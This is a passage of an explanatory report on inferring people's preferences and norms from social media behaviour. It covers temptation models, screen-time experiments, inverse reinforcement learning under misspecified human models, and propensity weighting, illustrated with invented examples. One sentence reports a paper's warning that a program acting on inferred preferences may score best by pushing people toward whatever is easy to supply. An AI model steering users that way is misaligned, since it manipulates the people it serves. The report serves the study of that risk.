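| 0.9 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 (a visit would bring −4) |

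Each of the first three changes lengthens sessions, so the platform believes it is improving. After the fourth, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation changes, sessions are longest exactly when the user's benefit from visiting reaches zero. This fits the familiar case of a very heavy user who announces that they are deleting their account. But the result assumes that users foresee how long they will stay. People who underestimate the pull of an app would keep visiting even when it left them worse off.

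More tempting content may also be more enjoyable, so it is not always worse. If $v$ in the table increased with temptation, as $2 + 0.8p$, the benefit would rise from 5 to 6 at $p = 0.5$ before falling to zero at about $p = 0.9$. A long session can also be misleading when impulse plays no part. A user who needs to fix a tap may spend a long time watching ten slow videos because no short one is available.

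### Small amounts of better evidence

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use a little extra data to find out what kind of content they have before deciding how far to trust engagement. Even a small survey may show whether changes that lengthen sessions also make people more satisfied. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching.

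A platform can also ask people how much they wanted to watch. In the second example, users who answer honestly would say five items on average, while the log shows ten. The platform can then calculate $q = 0.8$ from the five wanted items and $p = 5/6$ from the five unwanted ones, which it could not do from the log alone. Reducing unwanted time should not become the goal, though, because people who never visit the platform also have no unwanted time.

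Some useful evidence is behavioral. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, temptation has probably increased. A suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so it should make little difference on the first platform and shorten many sessions on the second. If automatic playback increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. All these inferences rely on an assumption about how a break or automatic playback affects each self, which cannot be derived from the data. General proofs about biased demonstrators make this limit precise.

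### How much of their use people would give up in advance

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured the gap between planned and actual use. In 2020 the researchers recruited American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded screen time. The 1,933 people in the analysis spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers defined a self-control problem as using apps more than one would have chosen in advance, so they let a random group set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the phone blocked the app. Some people could override the block at once, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some could not override it at all.

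Nobody paid participants to set limits, although the surveys encouraged them to choose limits that matched their own idea of the right amount. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits strict enough to matter. Over 12 weeks, participants with the feature spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than people without it, a drop of 16%. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which people who always stuck to their plans would have no reason to do.

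To measure habit, the researchers paid another random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, so they valued much of their time on the apps at less than $2.50 an hour. After the payments stopped, their use stayed 19 minutes a day lower for three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the next three. Using an app today evidently makes people use it more later, which multiplies the effect of giving in to temptation. Allcott and colleagues combined the two experiments in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 of the 153 minutes a day.

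That figure is less certain than the 22 minutes. About half of it comes from how the model combines temptation with habit. The model predicts that limits will work better over time as habits weaken, but in the experiment they worked slightly less well. People also moved about half the time they saved to other apps on their phones. But the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted their volunteers to resemble American adults more closely.

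*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Discounting everyone's time by a third would therefore probably be far too large a correction for some people. The figures may also have changed since 2020, because feeds of short videos have become much more popular. And people can overuse something that is still worth having. The brief puts the annual loss from overuse in the United States at about $20 billion, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

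### Products that people use but wish nobody did

A person with perfect self-control can also spend hours on an app they would rather did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money users of TikTok or Instagram would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks. Then they asked the same question on the assumption that they would also offer money to all the other participating students at the university to deactivate. Last, they asked what users would pay, or need to be paid, for every participating student to deactivate, themselves included. The choices had real stakes, because the researchers would carry out some of them. The averages, which Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, also report,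 were as follows:

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The user, after others receive the same offer | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Every participating student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. Among users who wished everyone would deactivate, the most common reason they gave for still using the app was fear of missing out. It was the main reason for 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram.

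This trap can arise in the two-self model even without impulsive use. Suppose an hour on Instagram is worth 0.8 to a student and an hour with friends is worth 1, so she stays off the app. Once her friends are all on it, an hour away from it is worth only 0.5, so she joins. Her reflective self has made the right choice, and her net benefit in the model is positive, but she now gets 0.8 instead of 1. Neither her time on the app nor her decision to join shows that she would prefer that nobody used it.

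The researchers told students that the joint deactivation would go ahead only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at the university. For Instagram, participants put the chance of this at about 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively, so disbelief probably did not create the result. A general dislike of phones probably did not create it either, because students put a clearly positive value on navigation apps in the same questions.

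The size of the trap is less certain. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. For TikTok, that is little more than half the share from the payment experiment. But the questions differed, since the experiment was about four weeks without TikTok on one campus and the direct question was about a world without it. The sample also included only students, who may depend more than other people on the apps their friends use.

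A wish about what everyone does is closer to a norm than a wish about how to spend one's own evening, but it need not involve disapproval. The student may want her friends back without thinking they are wrong to post.

### What it costs to steer a feed

People who dislike what a feed shows them could try to retrain it by ignoring the posts they find tempting. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes when this is worth the effort. In this model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximize engagement and uses each response to infer the user's type.

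Suppose Maria, on reflection, values local news at 10 and a quarrel at 8, but quarrels hold her attention twice as long. Many other users do prefer quarrels, so the algorithm shows her quarrels by default. If she engages, she gets 8 now and each time after. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, but the algorithm infers that she is not one of those users and shows her news, worth 10, from then on.

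Let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be how much the next item counts for her compared with the present one. Engaging is worth $8/(1-\gamma)$ in total and refusing is worth $10\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so she should refuse only if $\gamma$ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a minimum planning horizon:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $r_b$ is the value of the better item and $r_a$ that of the tempting one. Maria has to look at least five items ahead. If a quarrel were worth 9 to her, she would have to look ten ahead. Users with a shorter horizon accept what the algorithm prefers to show them, and their records look the same as those of people who wanted quarrels all along.

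A "not interested" button would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance, because Maria could tell the algorithm what she wants without giving up every quarrel in the meantime. If the nuisance counts as a loss of 1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 items to 3.5.

Farsighted users leave misleading records too. When Maria ignores a quarrel she would have enjoyed, an analyst who reads this as dislike will underestimate what the quarrel was worth to her. Shirali's result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each kind of user behaves. Real users are less sure what they want and how the algorithm will respond, which probably makes steering harder.

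### Whether the reflective self is the true one

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones. Their numbers depend on this assumption because the net benefit leaves out anything the impulsive self enjoys. In the second example, if each of the five unwanted items had given the user a moment's pleasure worth 1, counting that pleasure would raise the net benefit from 0 to 5.

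The limits people set in *Digital Addiction* provide some evidence for the reflective self. Most people still had their limits weeks after the last survey, when they knew what living with them was like. They also reported less compulsive phone use and were more likely to say that their phone made their life better. But the effect on an index of overall well-being was small and not statistically significant. People who were paid to cut down improved slightly on that index, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness and life satisfaction did not clearly change.

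Other results suggest that the plans were partly wrong. Based on participants' earlier use, their limits would have saved 53 minutes a day, but they saved only 22, mostly because people overrode them. Some overrides were surely lapses, but others may have been good decisions by someone stuck at a station or in the middle of a conversation with a friend. The waiting times can help distinguish the two. Allcott and colleagues point out that if temptation fades quickly, what someone chooses after a short wait should be closer to what they prefer. By that reasoning, an override after a 20-minute wait is better evidence than an immediate override that the limit was badly set.

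Plans can also reflect who people would like to be. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall that one of them joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs, ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* first, and returned it unwatched four months later. A recommender that relied on this choice would have kept sending long films to someone who wasn't watching them. But the viewer did eventually watch it, on a 15-hour flight, so the wish to see it was real.

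Anwar and colleagues model both choices and ratings without saying which reflects a person's true self. In their model, each item has enrichment $u$ (its value) and temptation $t$ (its immediate appeal). What people choose depends on $\lambda_C u + (1-\lambda_C)t$, and how they rate it afterwards depends on $\lambda_F u + (1-\lambda_F)t$. Each $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much enrichment counts. The key assumption is that $\lambda_F$ is larger than $\lambda_C$, meaning that people are more reflective when they rate something than when they choose it. With data on both choices and ratings, an analyst can estimate $u$ and $t$ separately. The assumption is plausible for films, but if people rate a documentary highly because they feel they ought to have liked it, the model would overestimate its enrichment.

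Sometimes a user's conflicting preferences are both valid. Shirali describes a user who wants calm music while working and a favorite singer's distracting songs while relaxing. An analyst who labeled the singer a temptation would be right only while the user was working. Not everyone has a settled long-term view to infer. Allcott and colleagues note that adolescents may not yet have clear preferences about how much social media is good for them.

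The safest evidence of what an adult wants is probably a choice they make in advance, keep to when they could easily change it, and still endorse afterwards. If Maria hides quarrels from her feed on Sunday, leaves them hidden all week and is glad of it the next Sunday, an analyst has good reason to say she wants a calmer feed. If she unhides them every evening and regrets it every morning, the analyst should record the conflict and not decide which of the two shows what she wants.

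## What can be learned from biased demonstrators

In the two-self model, even a complete record of session lengths cannot always show how much of a session the user wanted. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an analyst who could predict everything a person will ever do could not work out from that behavior alone what the person values. The analyst also needs an assumption about how the person turns values into actions. Other researchers have studied which assumptions work, how wrong they can be before the inference fails, and whether a program can learn them from data.

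### One insult, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. One part is the reward function $R$. The other is a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behavior and so contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. It is a behavior model in the most general form. If $\pi$ is what the person would do in every possible situation, the pair has to satisfy

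$$p(R) = \pi$$

The analyst sees only $\pi$, and many pairs produce it. Three of them are very simple:

- A rational planner picks whatever has the highest reward. The reward function gives 1 to each thing the person actually does and 0 to everything else.
- A perverse planner picks whatever has the lowest reward. The reward function gives −1 to each thing the person actually does and 0 to everything else.
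- An indifferent planner produces the same behavior whatever the reward function is. The reward function is 0 everywhere.

Maria's insulting reply to the stranger fits all three explanations. She may have wanted to insult him. She may have wanted to be civil and done the opposite, as she does with everything she wants. Or she may have wanted nothing, and insults sneering strangers by reflex. Reading another thousand of her comments wouldn't help, because each explanation already predicts every one of them. The indifferent planner even fits any reward function, so the analyst cannot rule any out.

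When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule fails here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A programmer can turn a sensible account of Maria into its opposite by adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward function. The two programs are almost equally long, so the analyst cannot use simplicity to determine whether Maria values civility or hates it.

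The three simple pairs do even better by this measure, because each needs little more than a description of the behavior itself. A sensible account would also have to describe Maria's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a shopper would have to include that difference. They argue that the sensible account is more complex but do not prove it, while the result about the minus signs holds in any reasonable programming language. Other measures of simplicity do not help much either. The indifferent pair has the simplest reward function, and the rational and perverse pairs have the simplest planners.

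People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Nobody could have learned these from observation alone. The researchers hope that a program with a few such assumptions could infer the rest from enough data.

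Modest assumptions rule out the strangest explanations. If people do what they want more often than the opposite, Maria is not perverse, and if people who bother to type a reply usually want something, she is not indifferent. Two ordinary explanations remain: she wanted to hurt the stranger, or she wanted to defend her town and lost her temper. Her friends might disagree about which is right, and people from different cultures might disagree even more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. The analyst needs either a stronger assumption or another kind of evidence to choose between the two explanations.

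How a person reached a decision could provide such evidence. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been betting as if his were stronger. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The call is the same either way, but knowing whether she was looking at the cards or at Bob would help show what she wanted. For Maria, it might matter whether she typed the insult in four seconds or spent ten minutes making it harsher, though even that is only a clue.

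*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that an analyst who knows both a person's behavior and their planner can deduce the reward function. This is the reason for studying biases. However, if the planner produces the same behavior whatever the person values, knowing the planner reveals nothing about those values.

### A push that the analyst leaves out

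A small example shows what can go wrong when the assumed planner is plausible but incomplete. A user repeatedly chooses between an angry post and a calm one, and picks the angry one 80% of the time. Let $v$ be how much more the user values the angry post. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann model gives

$$v = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

so the analyst reports a clear preference for anger. But suppose the interface displays the angry post first and opens the replies under it automatically, which adds a push $b = 2$ towards it. The probability of picking the angry post is then

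$$P(\text{angry}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(v + b))}$$

and the observed 80% means that $v + b = 1.39$. The true value of $v$ is therefore $-0.61$. Without the push, the user would pick the angry post only about 35% of the time. The analyst has reported a strong taste for anger in someone who prefers calm posts by nearly two to one.

A push of 2 is not extreme. If a feed contains $k$ angry posts for every calm one, and the posts are otherwise alike, the mix alone adds a push of $\ln k$, so a ratio of about 7.4 to 1 would produce a push of 2.

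No amount of data from the pushed interface would correct the mistake, because 80% is equally consistent with $v = 1.39$ and no push, $v = -0.61$ and a push of 2, or any other pair that adds up to 1.39. Observing the same user with the push switched off would settle it:

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{on}}}{1 - P_{\text{on}}} = v + b \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{P_{\text{off}}}{1 - P_{\text{off}}} = v$$

If the user picks the angry post 80% of the time with the push and 35% without it, the second equation gives $v \approx -0.6$ and the difference between the two equations gives $b \approx 2$. The analyst has to know when the push was on, but not how strong it was. With a hundred choices in each condition, the margin of error on $v$ would be about 0.4, small enough to show that this user prefers calm. If the analyst does not know $\beta$, the equations give $\beta v$ and $\beta b$ instead. These still show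 which post the user prefers and how large the preference is relative to the push.

Similar results exist for decisions that unfold over time. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an analyst can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by observing the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences.

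The calculation requires the push to be fully off in the second condition. This is hard to arrange. In the experiment on X, people who had used the algorithmic feed kept following accounts they had found through it, even in chronological order. Users' values must also be the same in both conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this problem with people who buy a product only after seeing an ad. The ad may have overridden what they want, or it may have told them about something they were glad to find. Sales figures with and without the ad are the same in either case. We can reasonably assume that values stay fixed when only the order of two posts changes. The assumption is less reasonable for a post that tells Maria about a threat to her town, because the post may make her angry and give her good reason to want different things.

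The same paper describes a further danger when a program acts on what it infers. If the program gives even a small probability to people truly wanting whatever it has pushed them towards, it may score best by pushing them towards something easy to supply.

### How wrong a behavior model can be

Every behavior model leaves something out, so it matters how much error a model can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) answers this for the three most common models, assuming unlimited data. The weaker of its two standards of success requires only that the inferred reward function imply the same best behavior as the true one, while the stricter standard requires it to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. The table gives the errors that each model tolerates when the analyst is right about the environment and about how people value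 the future.

| Assumed model | Best behavior still correct | Full ranking still correct |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | No error tolerated | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | Any error, if the best action in each situation remains the most common one | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy, a version of maximum-entropy IRL | No simple rule | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

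The Boltzmann model can therefore tolerate almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as people still choose the best option more often than any other. The 80% example breaks this condition because the user usually picks the post they value less. If the push had been 0.5 instead of 2, the user would have picked the angry post about 47% of the time. The analyst would then have correctly inferred that the user preferred calm, but underestimated how strongly.

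A wrong $\beta$ doesn't change the ranking of one person's preferences, because it scales all of that person's rewards by the same factor. With limited data, though, it can make an analyst far too confident. It also matters when an analyst combines several people's rewards to infer a norm. Suppose two users hold opposite views equally strongly, but one acts on them consistently ($\beta = 3$) and the other erratically ($\beta = 1$). An analyst who assumes $\beta = 1$ for both will conclude that the consistent user cares three times as much, and adding up the inferred rewards will give that user's view three times the weight.

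Errors about how much people value future rewards are more dangerous. Suppose a calm reply would bring Maria a friendly answer the next day, worth 10 to her when it arrives, while an insult would bring satisfaction worth 8 immediately. She values tomorrow's rewards at 70% of today's, so the friendly answer is worth 7 to her now, and with $\beta = 1$ she writes the insult 73% of the time. An analyst who knows that the insult is worth 8 but assumes that she values tomorrow's rewards at 90% will calculate that the friendly answer is worth only about 7.8 when it arrives, and conclude that she values hurting a stranger more than being on good terms with one, when the opposite is true.

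Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that no standard model guarantees the right answer if the analyst is wrong about how people discount the future or about what their actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even small errors of this kind can do substantial damage, although the two had earlier presumed otherwise. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all behavior identically, to 1, where one ranking is the reverse of the other. However slightly the analyst misjudges discounting or consequences, some reward functions lead to an inference at least 0.5 away from the truth.

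They also prove that small errors in the observed behavior can have large effects. This applies to any model in which a small change in values produces a small change in behavior, including the Boltzmann model. For example, suppose a user values angry posts over calm ones by only 0.02 and so picks them 50.5% of the time. If the record shows 49.5%, the analyst infers the opposite preference. This reversal may not matter much, since the user hardly cares either way, but the measure of distance doesn't account for how strongly people care.

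The result about consequences may be the most troubling one for an outside researcher. A ranking algorithm largely determines what happens after Maria replies, including who sees her reply and what the feed shows her next. The researcher cannot observe this algorithm, and the platform keeps changing it. Users do not know how it works either, so they may act on mistaken beliefs about what a reply will lead to.

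These results all describe the worst case across every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate note that the worst cases might disappear if the analyst considered only plausible reward functions, provided the true one was among them. They recommend using IRL cautiously, checking the reward functions it produces, and combining it with other data.

### Whether better models give better answers

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) find reason to hope that improving a model of the demonstrator helps, but they first show that a slightly wrong model can produce a very wrong answer. For problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel, and for any set of recorded actions, they construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes. The error in the inferred reward is still more than half the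 greatest possible, measured in squared distance.

The construction relies on a kind of bias that nobody expects real people to have. It biases the demonstrator at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. In one example, the demonstrator is a billion times as likely as the model assumes to choose actions in a tiny interval around the recorded one, but only if they hold certain values.

Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, strong log-concavity, that rules such cases out. Roughly, as the reward for one option rises, an option that has lost appeal must not regain it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch to vanilla. They prove that, under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the behavior model, so a better model gives a tighter guarantee.

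They also tested this with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer where each player was trying to land. Players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed nearly perfect play misjudged the target. The error fell as the researchers mixed more of the players' real habits into the model, and they saw no sign that a small flaw in the model caused a large error.

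Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and do not establish when their main condition holds. They also criticize how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still lead to opposite behavior.

The 80% example illustrates both positions. The error in the analyst's estimate of $v$ equals the push that the model omits, so halving the omitted push halves the error, as Hong and colleagues would hope. But reducing the omitted push from 2 to 1 still leaves an estimate of 0.39, so the analyst still reports a preference for anger. That conclusion changes only when the omitted push falls below 0.61. An analyst who only wants to know which side of a question someone is on may therefore see no benefit from improving the model until it is quite good.

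In Lunar Lander, the researchers knew where the pad was, so they could measure how much the error shrank. Nobody knows a social media user's true values in the same way, so an analyst could keep improving a model without being able to tell how much error remained.

### Choosing only from what the feed shows

The behavior model also includes the choice set, meaning the options the person is assumed to have chosen from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

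The researchers simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid with patches of lava, while a program inferred how much they minded lava and long routes. They varied which routes the simulated person could choose from and which routes the program thought were available. In the typical trial, the mistake made no difference to how the program would later behave. The average harm depended on the kind of mistake:

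| Options the program wrongly assumed or left out | Average loss from the mistake |
|---|---|
| Each side had options the other lacked, and both had the best one | −0.001 |
| The program added options the person did not have, including the best one | 0.228 |
| The program added the best option and also left out some that the person had | 2.059 |

The last average is imprecise because a few extreme cases in 24 trials account for much of it. In those cases, the program infers the opposite of what the person wants. This happens when the person picks the least bad of several poor options and the program compares that choice only with better ones, which makes it look like the worst available.

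A feed can easily produce this mistake. Suppose Maria dislikes heated posts, but her feed contains four posts with heat scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9. She replies to the mildest one. An analyst who does not know what was in her feed compares the post with a sample from the rest of the platform, which has scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Before looking, the analyst thinks it equally likely that each point of heat adds one unit of value for her or takes one away. Using the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the results are as follows:

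| Posts that the analyst assumes she could choose from | Inference after her reply |
|---|---|
| Her actual feed (6, 7, 8, 9) | 95% sure that she dislikes heat |
| The sample and her post (1, 2, 3, 4, 6) | 99.5% sure that she likes heat |
| The sample and her whole feed (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9) | 88% sure that she likes heat |

Freedman and colleagues suggest that when the options are uncertain, a program should assume too many rather than too few, because this makes the complete reversal less likely. In Maria's case, assuming too many makes the analyst less confident in the wrong answer but does not correct it. Only a record of what the feed displayed gives the right answer. Platforms have such records, but outside researchers usually do not. Even a platform's record is imperfect, because Maria, like the shopper, may not have noticed everything on the screen.

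IRL has been more successful where the options are well known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes its use in Google Maps to learn drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The road network determines which routes a driver could have taken, and no one changes it for each driver to prolong their trip.

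### When biased behavior is more informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that biased behavior can reveal more about a person's values than perfectly rational behavior, if the analyst models the bias correctly.

In one simulation, a driver has to merge into a lane between other cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges safely behind the car in front, whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally. The program had to infer which of four possible sets of preferences the driver had. It typically gave the true set a probability of 25%, no better than a blind guess, after watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead, and about 50% after watching drivers who planned only three.

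The study also tested eight kinds of bias in small random environments, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. With enough data, seven of them could make behavior more informative than perfectly rational behavior. The exception was a bias that distorts how people weigh gains and losses.

If a user never answers sneering posts, her silence doesn't show whether they hurt her or bore her. An impulsive user who answers only sneers about her home town reveals that she cares about the town. But an analyst who doesn't know she is impulsive will mistake her replies for a taste for quarrels.

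The advantage disappears without a suitable model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues used the Boltzmann model, which treats bias as random noise, the inference could be worse than if the program had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. In many cases, however, a model with the right kind of bias at the wrong strength was enough. For short-sighted people, even a model of the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than the Boltzmann model.

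These results come from simulations because researchers would have to know real people's values already to measure how well a method recovers them. Research on norms has the same problem. Researchers could ask people what they value, but would then need an assumption about how biases affect the answers.

### Learning the bias from data

A program might try to infer a person's biases together with their values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They gave a program models of specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and used Bayesian inference to estimate the biases and the preferences at once, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. The paper also shows that the Boltzmann model can fail when someone keeps making the same mistake.

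Some biases leave traces that no unbiased person would. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future steeply and the distant future much less. In a common version, a reward $r$ that is $d$ days away is worth

$$\frac{r}{1 + kd}$$

where $k$ measures how impatient the person is. Suppose a quarrel tonight is worth 6 to Maria and a clear head tomorrow is worth 10, and that $k = 1$. Tonight, the quarrel is worth 6 and the clear head only 5, so she quarrels. But a week in advance, the quarrel was worth 0.75 and the clear head 1.11, so she would have chosen to block heated posts for that evening. Someone who discounts each day by the same percentage would never change their mind in this way. If Maria repeatedly sets up a block and then removes it, a program that includes hyperbolic discounting among its options can explain both choices with one set of values and estimate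 $k$.

The program can find only the biases that its designers included. Shah and colleagues tried to remove this restriction in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, where a program learned the bias from demonstrations of many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues add that learning the bias improved only slightly on the Boltzmann model. Shah and colleagues attributed the small improvement to the unreliable neural network that did the planning. Better networks might help, but they would not remove the need for prior knowledge, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to any program that learns only from behavior.

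Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, shows that the two fields use nearly the same equations but interpret them differently. IRL researchers often treat the randomness in the Boltzmann model as error, while economists attribute it to reasons that the person knows and the analyst does not. If Maria usually scrolls past sneers but answers one today, an IRL researcher may call it a slip, while an economist would assume that something about today made answering worthwhile. Both interpretations fit the data equally well, so a good fit does not show that people make mistakes. Neither field's standard model includes a constant push from the interface, so both count its effect as part of the person's estimated reward.

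An analyst who knows nothing in advance has to infer a person's rewards, how much they discount future rewards, and their beliefs about what each action leads to. By the survey's formula, a model with 12 situations and six actions, the size of the one researchers fitted to Reddit users, has 925 unknown numbers. Knowing exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation supplies only 60 numbers. Economists usually close the gap by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate, that the discount rate is known, and that one action in each situation has a known reward, often zero.

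An analyst could not detect a mistake in the last assumption from the data. Suppose that for Maria, leaving an insult on social media unanswered feels like a loss of 2, and answering it is a chore that feels like a loss of 1. With $\beta = 1$, she answers 73% of the time. An analyst who sets the value of scrolling past to zero, which seems natural, will infer that answering is worth +1 to her. The model would predict her behavior perfectly, but the analyst would wrongly conclude that she likes to argue, when she is reluctantly defending a norm.

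Researchers can also start from a situation in which they know what people want. The survey describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, which let the researchers infer from the direction of each serve what players believed about their chances. A similar experiment could measure how strongly an interface pushes users toward angry posts. Researchers would pay users for every calm post they chose and record how often they still chose angry ones. They would then adjust for the estimated push when inferring the same users' preferences from their unpaid choices. This would work only if the display affected people equally whether or not they were paid. Payment might make them more careful, in which case the experiment would underestimate the push.

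## Correcting for who posts, what is shown and who approves

An analyst who knows how much more often a feed shows one kind of post than another can correct for the difference with simple arithmetic. The same arithmetic can keep prolific users from outweighing everyone else. An invented forum of 1,000 members illustrates how much this can correct. On this forum, 100 members think insults are acceptable and 900 do not. The 100 write ten comments each and put an insult in half of them. The 900 write one comment each, and a tenth of those contain an insult, because people sometimes do what they disapprove of.

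Together the members write 1,900 comments, of which 590 contain an insult. The feed shows insulting comments three times as often as the others. Depending on what the analyst counts, the same forum gives four different figures:

| What the analyst counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Insults among the comments people see | 57% |
| Insults among the comments people write | 31% |
| Insults in the average member's comments | 14% |
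| Members who accept insults | 10% |

An analyst can use reweighting to correct the estimate from 57% to 31% and then to 14%, but can't use it to infer what members approve of from what they do.

### Dividing by the chance of being observed

The method is called inverse propensity weighting, and statisticians used it in surveys and medical studies before anyone applied it to feeds. A propensity is the probability that an observation is recorded. If one kind of comment has a one in ten chance of being recorded, each recorded comment stands for ten, so the analyst counts it ten times.

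Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought the method to recommender systems, where people mostly rate films they chose to watch. To estimate the average of some quantity $y$ over $N$ cases, the analyst computes

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \text{ observed}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the propensity of case $i$. The case enters the sum with probability $p_i$ and then contributes $y_i/p_i$, so on average it contributes $p_i \times y_i/p_i = y_i$, exactly what it would contribute if the analyst always saw it. A common variant divides by the total of the weights instead of by $N$:

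$$\frac{\sum_{i \text{ observed}} y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i \text{ observed}} 1/p_i}$$

This version has a small bias, but its estimates usually vary less from sample to sample. It also needs only relative propensities, because any constant factor cancels.

In the forum, $y$ is 1 for an insult and 0 for anything else. For every 1,310 views of ordinary comments there are 1,770 views of insulting ones. An insulting comment is three times as likely to be seen as an ordinary one, so each view of an insulting comment gets a weight of 1/3. The 1,770 views then count as 590, and insults make up $590/(590 + 1{,}310)$, or 31%, of the weighted total.

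To count members equally, the analyst also divides by the number of comments each author wrote, since an author of ten comments is ten times as likely to turn up in a random draw as an author of one. The heavy posters' 500 insults then count as 50, the other members' 90 still count as 90, and all 1,900 comments count as 1,000, so the rate of insults is 14%. Neither this figure nor the earlier 31% is the "true" rate, but the 14% is the better guide to the descriptive norm because it describes the members rather than the conversation.

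Schnabel and colleagues tried the method on song ratings from Yahoo, where users had chosen which songs to rate. A program trained on those ratings then predicted how 5,400 users would rate randomly selected songs. Weighting reduced its average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test, 290 people rated coats in a mock online shop, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

The difference may be partly due to how the researchers estimated the propensities. For the songs, they used a small random sample. If one-star ratings made up half of such a sample but only a quarter of the ratings people volunteered, the analyst would know to double their share. For the coats, the researchers relied on characteristics such as the shopper's age and the coat's color. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

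### Finding the propensities

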